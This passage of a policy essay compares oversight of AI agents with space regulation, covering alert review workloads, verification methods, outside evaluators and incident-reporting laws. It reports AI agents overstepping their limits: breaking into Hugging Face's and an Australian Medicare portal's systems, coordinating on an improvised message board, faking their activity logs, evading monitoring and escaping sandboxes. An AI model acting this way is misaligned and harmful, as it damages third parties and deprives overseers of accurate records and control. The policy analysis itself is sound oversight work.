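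Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants developers to work with outside evaluators on verified reports of how much step-by-step reasoning their models can do unseen, including models used only internally. These figures would help a supervisor decide whether an agent with a new model can keep its old permission. If the new model can do the whole task without writing anything down, a condition that relied on reading its reasoning no longer works, even though the deployer has changed nothing.

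### What OpenAI says it monitors

OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October 2026, it said that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Training runs and evaluations need monitoring because agents can already do real damage during them, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An outside test had found gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents.

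This coverage is broader than any law requires and includes internal models, which the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out. But this is the company's own account of its practice. It also concerns training and testing, so it doesn't assure the furniture retailer that anyone at OpenAI is watching the refund agent.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the Mythos 5 incident. It tightened the agents' internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a government institute that specialises in dangerous AI behaviour added real-time monitoring only after an incident, a chain of kiosks is unlikely to have it.

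### What EU law asks for

Three articles of the AI Act deal with high-risk systems once they are in use. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow those instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. They therefore have no duty to keep reasoning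 that only the developer can see.

Article 72 requires providers to run a "post-market monitoring" system. They must collect and analyse data, some of it from deployers, on how the AI system performs throughout its life, to check that it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which matters for agents that pass work to each other. Providers set this out in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

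None of the three articles gives a regulator a current view of what an agent is doing. The authority can read the plan, ask for logs and receive reports of serious incidents, but the rest of the time it depends on the company. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. They also find the deployer's duties thin. Article 26 leaves fairly open what oversight must involve, and the duty to monitor depends on the provider's instructions. Certain deployers, such as public bodies and lenders, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start and send the authority the results. Gardhouse and colleagues object that these assessments are done only once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may change regularly in between.

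The criticism is fair, but a live copy of every log would not solve the problem. No authority could read it all, and it would be full of customers' names, complaints and bank details. It would be more practical for the deployer to send something closer to ephemeris data, such as a short daily message in a standard format. The message could give the model version, the number of actions of each type, the number of alerts, how many of them a person reviewed, and any hours when the monitor was off. It would show within a day that a company had stopped reading its alerts, although it would not show what the agent was doing, just as ephemeris data do not show what a satellite is doing.

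### Who reads the alerts

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, and misses one harmful action. Reviewing these alerts at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, so the company needs ten or eleven reviewers working a full day, every day of the year.

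Those alerts include about 111 false alarms for each harmful action, so a reviewer would probably start to click through them without reading after a while. A monitor that caught every harmful action would produce 1,010 alerts instead of 1,009, so the workload would hardly change. Almost all of it comes from false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would cut the review time to about nine hours, but a monitor that flags fewer actions usually catches fewer harmful ones too.

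The company can instead choose which alerts people review. Say 2% of the actions, or 20,000 a day, are high-risk because they move money, delete records or change someone's access. Reviewers check every alert about these actions and a random 5% of the alerts about other actions. The share of harmful actions they catch depends heavily on how many of the harmful actions are in the high-risk group.

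| Method | Alerts reviewed per day | Hours of review | Harmful actions found, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 1,009 | 84 | 9 |
| Risk-based sampling, if 8 of the 10 are high-risk | 76 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Risk-based sampling, if only 4 of the 10 are high-risk | 73 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

If the company has done a good job of sorting its agent's actions by risk, one person can replace a team of ten and still find about four-fifths of the harmful actions the team would have found. If the sorting is poor, that person finds less than half, and the daily workload looks the same. The only warning comes from the random 5% sample, which turns up a harmful action about once every 11 days when the sorting is good and about once every four days when it is poor, so poor sorting could take a month or two to notice. A supervisor should therefore ask how the company decided what counts as high-risk,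 and when it last checked.

A second automated check can also shorten the queue. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's answers, improves monitoring. If a second check of this kind kept 90% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones, people would have 58 alerts to review, about five hours' work, and would find 8 of the 10 harmful actions. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two similar AI models may well overlook the same things.

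Timing matters as much as the number of reviewers. If the agent goes ahead while an alert waits in the queue, the reviewer can only deal with the consequences afterwards. The company could hold every flagged action until someone has looked at it. This would delay only about one harmless action in a thousand. A furniture retailer could easily tolerate that, provided the queue doesn't build up overnight. Delays would be much harder to accept for an agent that controls machinery or defends a network, because waiting can itself do damage.

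All these figures also assume that someone knows the monitor catches 90%. Reviewing alerts cannot establish that, because missed actions never become alerts. Reviewing a random sample of the actions the monitor let through is too slow. In the well-sorted case, a team that checked 200 unflagged high-risk actions a day would spend nearly 17 hours a day on them and find a missed harmful action about every four months. It takes much less work to plant harmful actions in a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone, and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 83% and 95% for harmful actions like the planted ones, but it could be much lower for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

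## Check the operator's and developer's word

If a company plants 100 harmful actions to test its monitor and the monitor catches 90, the company has good evidence about the monitor, but the supervisor has only the company's word for the result. The supervisor also relies on the company's word for most of what it learns about an agent. There are five common ways to check a company's word, listed from weakest to strongest.

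| Method | What the supervisor gets | How a dishonest company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed statement that the company complies | Sign it anyway |
| Periodic report | Figures and events, in a set form at set times | Leave things out |
| Document audit | The records behind the figures | Keep no record, or keep it somewhere else |
| On-site inspection | A view of the system at work and the people who run it | Prepare for the visit |
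| Independent observation | Evidence that the company doesn't control | Hide the conduct itself from every observer |

An attestation has some value because it ties a named person to a definite claim. If a stronger method of checking later shows that the claim was false, the regulator can impose a penalty. The ranking of methods by strength is only a rough guide, since a careful audit of documents can reveal more than a hurried visit.

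### What space regulators can check

The voluntary American certificate for novel space missions relies mostly on the two weakest methods. In its proposal, the Office of Space Commerce says supervision may rely on "periodic attestations, limited reporting, or other non-intrusive means", but doesn't specify how often. Closer review may follow if the mission changes materially, if there are credible signs that the company is breaking its commitments, or if new concerns arise about national security, foreign policy or public safety. A company that doesn't correct a breach can lose its certificate, and other regulators might then act too.

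It is unclear how the office would learn that one of these things had happened. The company has to give "timely notice" of a material change, such as a new owner or a redesigned safety-critical system, and the office then decides whether to amend the certificate or require a new one. A company is unlikely to report signs of a breach in its own attestation, so they would mostly have to come from someone else. Applicants also attest that their spacecraft is not a weapon, and the proposal mentions no inspection that would confirm it. Perry and Stimers (2026) pointed out in *Office of Space Commerce Proposes New Certification for Novel Space Activities* that the substantive requirements had not yet been worked out, so companies did not know exactly what they would be attesting to.

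Several national laws allow inspections. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 lets the government include in a licence the right to inspect a company's facilities and test its equipment. France's 2008 law gives authorised officials access to the premises where a company conducts space operations, and to the space object itself. In the United States, companies with a launch licence must let federal officers observe their work and that of their contractors, and FAA inspectors regularly attend launches. Other countries name a supervisor more clearly than they describe its powers. In the COPUOS overview, for example, the summary for Brazil lists the national space agency as responsible for "controlling, monitoring and supervising" space activities but mentions no right to enter a building.

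Regulators appear to publish little about how often they visit satellite operators after launch. On such a visit, an inspector in the control room could check that someone answers collision warnings at night. But the inspector could not reach the satellite, so France's right of access to the space object is mainly useful before launch.

Tracking makes up for much of this. The US Space Force follows objects in orbit with radar and telescopes and shares the orbits of most of them with anyone who registers. Companies such as LeoLabs sell measurements from their own radars, other governments run their own networks, and amateurs with modest telescopes regularly find satellites whose orbits governments don't publish. If an operator reports that its satellite has moved to a lower orbit but radar finds it in the old one, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. China was able to complain about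 Starlink satellites near its space station without help from SpaceX.

Tracking is so useful because the danger space regulators worry about most, a collision, depends on where satellites are, and position is the easiest thing to observe from outside. Satellites reflect radar whether or not their operators cooperate. The observers are also rivals, so a mistake or a lie by one of them is likely to come out. Tracking also makes the weaker methods more reliable, because an operator has little reason to file a false path when several outsiders can measure the true one.

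It works less well for small objects and for manoeuvres between two observations. Like ephemeris data, it is also less useful for checking what a spacecraft is doing. Earendil-1 is a partial exception, since astronomers would notice if its mirror lit up their observatory, regardless of Reflect Orbital's pointing schedule.

### Why agents are harder to observe

A government that copied the Space Commerce certificate for AI agents would get attestations but have nothing like radar to check them against. Outsiders can see some of what an agent does. A payment company has a record of refunds, and a supervisor could pose as a customer with a broken sofa to test whether a retailer's agent grants refunds too easily. Such tests need no cooperation from the company, but they reach only agents that deal with the public, and an agent may behave unusually well if it detects signs of a test. An agent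 that works inside a developer's own network may leave no trace outside it until something goes wrong.

Even then, the trace may be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. The search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. That batch contained a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January, whereas a satellite in the wrong orbit would probably be noticed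 sooner.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases again and no others as serious. This was a thorough response, but an outsider would have difficulty confirming the result by sampling. If there were ten missed break-ins among the roughly 472 million transcripts the first scan set aside, an inspector would need to read about 122 million of them, or about a quarter, to have a 95% chance of finding even one. As with a monitor, the inspector could instead plant known cases and check whether the search finds them, which would take far less work. The inspector would also want a second review by a model other than Claude.

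### What outside evaluators have been able to see

METR has done much of the outside checking of the largest developers so far. Its October 2026 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, sets out how developers could work with it to give the public better evidence about their internal use of AI. It covers three subjects, and each calls for different access:

- **Alignment**, or whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. METR would analyse the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse. That takes incident files and details of how the company trained the model.
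- **Control**, or whether internal agents could get away with serious harm. To test this properly, evaluators need to attack the company's monitoring system.
- **Acceleration**, or how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress. The evidence is in internal research data, which companies guard closely.

Developers have already given METR some of this access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their best internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and other non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside AI companies. Ordinary pre-release tests are much narrower. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it had ten working days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Most of that evidence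 came from Anthropic.

The closest equivalents to an on-site inspection so far are two exercises listed in METR's *Updates*. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and published the results in March. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new weaknesses. At OpenAI, the testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI could have truthfully attested that it monitored its agents without disclosing any of this.

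METR has also audited documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent.

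In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) on balance agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

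A supervisor should pay more attention to this reasoning than to the verdict. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, the verdict holds only until the model is replaced by a more capable one. UK AISI found that newer models more often escape a weak sandbox unnoticed, which suggests that this may happen soon. METR also described its review as "relatively lightweight". The review relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so METR could judge the argument but not check the facts for itself.

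METR had much more non-public data for a later assessment, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public and private versions of the risk report also differed in tone. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. In the private version, it also put its central estimate just below two, but added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Neither version was exactly false, but a reader of the public one would probably have inferred a lower number.

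### Auditors before standards

In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against.

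That would matter less if the profession already had its own methods, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that it does. An accountant can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements under settled rules, but AI companies seldom make safety claims in a standard form that anyone could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. Cotra thinks outside groups should aim to verify and audit, but worries that people talk about doing so as if the science were further along than it is.

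This is a good reason to be modest about judgments on catastrophic risk. It applies less to simpler facts, such as whether a monitor was running on a certain day or whether a deployer kept its logs. An auditor could check these facts now, and a supervisor of ordinary agents would need them more often than judgments on catastrophic risk.

### Who pays, who chooses and what they may publish

METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An organisation that builds its research around free use of a company's models stands to lose that use if the relationship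 sours. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it will disclose in its assessments any conflicts it cannot resolve.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few staff for the job anyway. The essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

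The objection about ties is serious, but METR's published findings don't seem lenient towards developers. The objection about power is harder to answer, because a developer chooses its evaluator and decides whether to invite it back, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a critical report. It is easier to change how evaluators are paid than who chooses them. A supervisor could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, so that companies would still bear the cost but no auditor would have to please a client.

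Publication terms have varied a good deal within a few months. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation before METR signed off on it. It could veto or redact the October review of its risk report, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

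This reason is fair, since publishing a rival's research methods is unlikely to make AI safer, but the public still can't examine the conclusions. A government inspector would also have to keep trade secrets, but could act on what they learned, for example by suspending a permission. METR can only publish what isn't secret and hope that others act on it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on staff who can explain which records matter and which questions nobody has asked. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety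 concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that gives outsiders deep access needs rules about confidential material, and an employee who cares about safety can still break them. But such rules can also be so broad that a frank conversation with an evaluator violates them, and the employer then rules on a dispute in which it has a stake. Whatever happened at OpenAI, employees elsewhere may now wonder which conversations could get them fired. A supervisor could reduce that doubt by agreeing with the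 company in writing, before an inspection starts, what staff may tell the inspector. It should also forbid retaliation for anything staff say within those limits, and let someone other than the employer decide whether an employee went beyond them.

### What an inspector should ask for

Someone inspecting the furniture retailer would need only the logs, the payment records, the alerts and an hour with the people who approve refunds. The rest of this list applies mainly to developers, and to deployers whose agents could do serious damage.

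| Access | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact model and version in use, including internal models | Whether the company tested the same system that it runs |
| The model's full written reasoning | Plans or excuses that a summary leaves out |
| Complete action logs, with a list of every place the company stores them | Incidents in records that the company's own search skipped |
| Records held by others, such as a payment company | Actions missing from the company's logs |
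| Permission to plant harmful actions and attack the monitor | How much the monitor misses |
| Alerts, with the time and result of each review | Whether anyone reads them, and how carefully |
| Incident files and unredacted risk reports | Where the company's private view differs from its public one |
| Details of training and of the tests used during it | Whether the model learned to behave well or only to pass the tests |
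| Private interviews with staff of the inspector's choice | Problems that nobody wrote down, and records the inspector didn't know to request |
| Visits without notice | How the company works when it hasn't prepared |

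## Require incidents to be reported

Inspectors visit a company only occasionally. Between visits, a supervisor usually hears about a harmful agent from the company that runs it, the victim or a journalist. Incident-reporting laws are meant to make the company report promptly, and whether they succeed depends largely on how legislators draft them.

A law must specify what triggers a report. "Death or injury" is easy to apply, but it would not cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's network and leaves without damaging anything. The law must also name who reports, since a developer and a deployer may each assume that the other has done it. It must set when the deadline starts as well as how long it runs, because "15 days after discovery" can be months after the event if nobody was looking. Reports should go to an office whose staff read them on the day they arrive. Companies are likely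 to write more frankly if that office keeps reports confidential, but confidentiality can leave the next victim without a warning. The office also needs instructions on what to do with reports, or it may just file them.

### Failures, close approaches and break-ups

American rocket companies have a fairly complete duty to report incidents. Under the FAA's rules, a company with a launch licence must notify the agency immediately of any "mishap" that kills or seriously injures someone, and within 24 hours of any other mishap. It must also send a preliminary written report within five days and investigate the cause, and it normally has to fix the problem before the FAA lets it launch again. Mishaps include near misses in which nobody was hurt, such as the malfunction of a safety-critical system or an event that the FAA judges to have created a high risk of serious injury.

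The reporting duties for satellites are looser. Operators must include close approaches, the equivalent of near misses, in their twice-yearly safety reports under part 100, but only as a total. This is probably the only workable method, because SpaceX has reported tens of thousands of avoidance manoeuvres in a single half-year, and no regulator could read an account of each one. Operators can count these manoeuvres consistently because they make them when the calculated chance of a collision passes a set figure.

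These reports may not show a satellite's failure until months later, when it is counted among the satellites out of service. They don't cover break-ups, but this matters less because outsiders can see them. When the communications satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in October 2024, the US Space Force and commercial trackers were counting the pieces within days. AI agents have no such trackers, so a reporting law for agents has to cover the kinds of events that satellite regulators can leave out.

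### Three laws that reach agents

The main incident-reporting duties that could apply to agents are in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The two state laws apply to "frontier" models, the most capable ones, which they define mainly by the computing power used in training.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
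| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models, with definitions close to California's |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some deception of the developer by the model | The same as California's |
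| Near misses | No | Only the deception | Only the deception |
| Deadline | 15 days after the company becomes aware, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer concludes that an incident has happened |
| Recipient | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office |
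| In force | In practice from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. New York dropped that threshold and adopted California's definition of an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

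These thresholds are very high for a duty that only requires a company to fill in a form. They are also a poor fit for most agents. The furniture retailer's agent could pay fraudulent refunds throughout Belgium without triggering any of the three laws, because issuing refunds is not a high-risk use in the EU and the loss would fall far short of a billion dollars.

The laws also differ in what happens to a report. A European authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. California exempted incident reports from its public-records law, although its emergency office can pass them to other parts of government. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still has to decide how to triage this information. They recommend that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Neither Article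 73 nor SB 53 requires a developer whose agent has attacked an organisation to warn that organisation. As Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, American state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to halt a system. A California official who receives an alarming report therefore has much less power than an FAA official who receives one about a rocket.

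### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and looking for information that would help them pass. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. METR later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

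OpenAI published a technical report in August, from which one can work out who knew what:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** A second alert followed after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and told the maker of the software about the flaw the next day.
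- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face told the public.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A third alert drew attention to unusual activity inside OpenAI, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face.
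- **20 July:** While investigating that alert, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be the intruders. It told Hugging Face and shut the test down.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face therefore noticed first, and OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion ended. According to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it by the time OpenAI noticed.

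SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force for these agents. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, reaches a similar but less certain conclusion. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception clause could apply. That clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

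One can reasonably argue that the clause did apply. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests may not help OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether the episode demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe, and the law gives little guidance on how to measure that. OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July at the latest, so if Snow was wrong, the company had to report it to California by 4 August, two weeks after it had told the public.

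If the RAISE Act had been in force, it would have raised the same doubt about deception, and any report would have been due by 23 July. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have required a report, because the high-risk duties had not started, a cybersecurity test is not a listed high-risk use, and the EU Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice for these developers, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, so a first report may have been due by 25 July. But a model used only inside the company did much of the work, and OpenAI could argue that the duty does not cover research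 tests. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the AI Office does not have to publish one.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But a shorter deadline after 20 July would have achieved little because the intrusion was already over. A duty to report near misses could have helped more. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report on what the internal team saw in May would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, or on 30 June under New York's 72-hour deadline.

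That assumes someone would have recognised a near miss. The on-call staff in June saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI says that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. The company now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The trigger for reporting a near miss should therefore be a plain fact that a tired engineer can check, such as "an agent reached a network it had no permission to use". A trigger that depends on whether the event increased catastrophic risk would probably have failed in June.

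### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In the other case, the breach was smaller but went unreported for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in the Australian parliament. All dates are in Australian time.

- **19 June:** OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.
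- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message that day.
- **11 September:** Staff found it in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that its portal had a vulnerability.
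- **19 September:** The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

The news took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, but it then knew for at least 29 more without telling Australia. The Australian government took the remaining nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was also unacceptable. OpenAI responded that it had notified the organisations concerned and was providing technical information. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or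 other personal information.

None of the three laws would have required a report. The breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI, so SB 53 did not apply. The RAISE Act was not in force and uses the same definition. Article 73 covers systems on the European market, but this was an internal agent that broke into an Australian portal. Even if the agent had attacked a European portal after December 2027, research on medical spending would probably not count as a high-risk use.

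Even if all the definitions had been broad enough, the deadlines would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach. Counting from 12 August, a report would have been due in New York by 15 August and in California by 27 August. Both dates are earlier than 10 September, but neither state had any connection with the portal, and neither law requires the developer to tell Australia. A useful duty would require the company to notify both the organisation its agent has harmed and the government of that organisation's country. A government that wants prompt reports about agents also needs a contact available at all hours, as the FCC expects satellite operators to have for collision warnings.

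A deadline that starts at discovery also rewards a company for not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through old records, and a company that hadn't done so might never have had to report it. The deadline could instead start when the company should have known about the incident, judged by the monitoring it had promised to do. That date would often be hard to prove, but a supervisor who can inspect alerts would at least have evidence, such as the record of 27 June.

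Voluntary disclosure has not been reliable. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face incident, but Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

### A test on 480 incidents

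Two cases from one company show little about how often reporting duties work. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, took a wider sample from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Of 1,365 records, they kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of deployed systems, leaving out deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance.

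They then checked each incident against nine provisions in the AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and the EU's data protection law. Software searched the descriptions and other recorded details for signs that someone had done what a provision requires. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" suggested that someone had withdrawn the system. For every provision that applied, the software classified the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

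In 82.9% of the incidents to which Article 73 seemed relevant, there was no sign that anyone had made a formal report. In 77.1% of all incidents, there was no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Companies withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly after harm had become public. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 456 of the 480 incidents, and the company's own monitoring detected the other 24.

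Mumtaz and colleagues found that 87.5% of the incidents a company detected itself (21 of 24) were at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected (about 24 of 456). They warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that incidents a company finds and fixes quietly rarely enter a public database.

A more serious problem with this comparison is that the software used the way an incident was detected as one of its signs of compliance with Article 72. An incident caught by a company's own monitoring was therefore likely to count as evidence of monitoring, so the method itself produced part of the large difference. It is plausible that internal monitoring improves compliance, but this comparison is not good evidence for it.

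The figure for missing reports should also be read with care, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply to any of these incidents, so a company that reported nothing usually broke no law. Reports to an authority are often confidential, and a database built from news stories would miss many of them. The study also did not compare the software's classifications with those of legal experts. It still provides fairly solid evidence that when an AI failure becomes public, someone outside the company has usually found it.

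Records kept inside companies show a very different pattern. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught most of the rest. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because cloud companies watch their services closely and count many small faults. But they suggest that a public database contains mainly the incidents that companies missed or did not announce.

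### What counts as one incident

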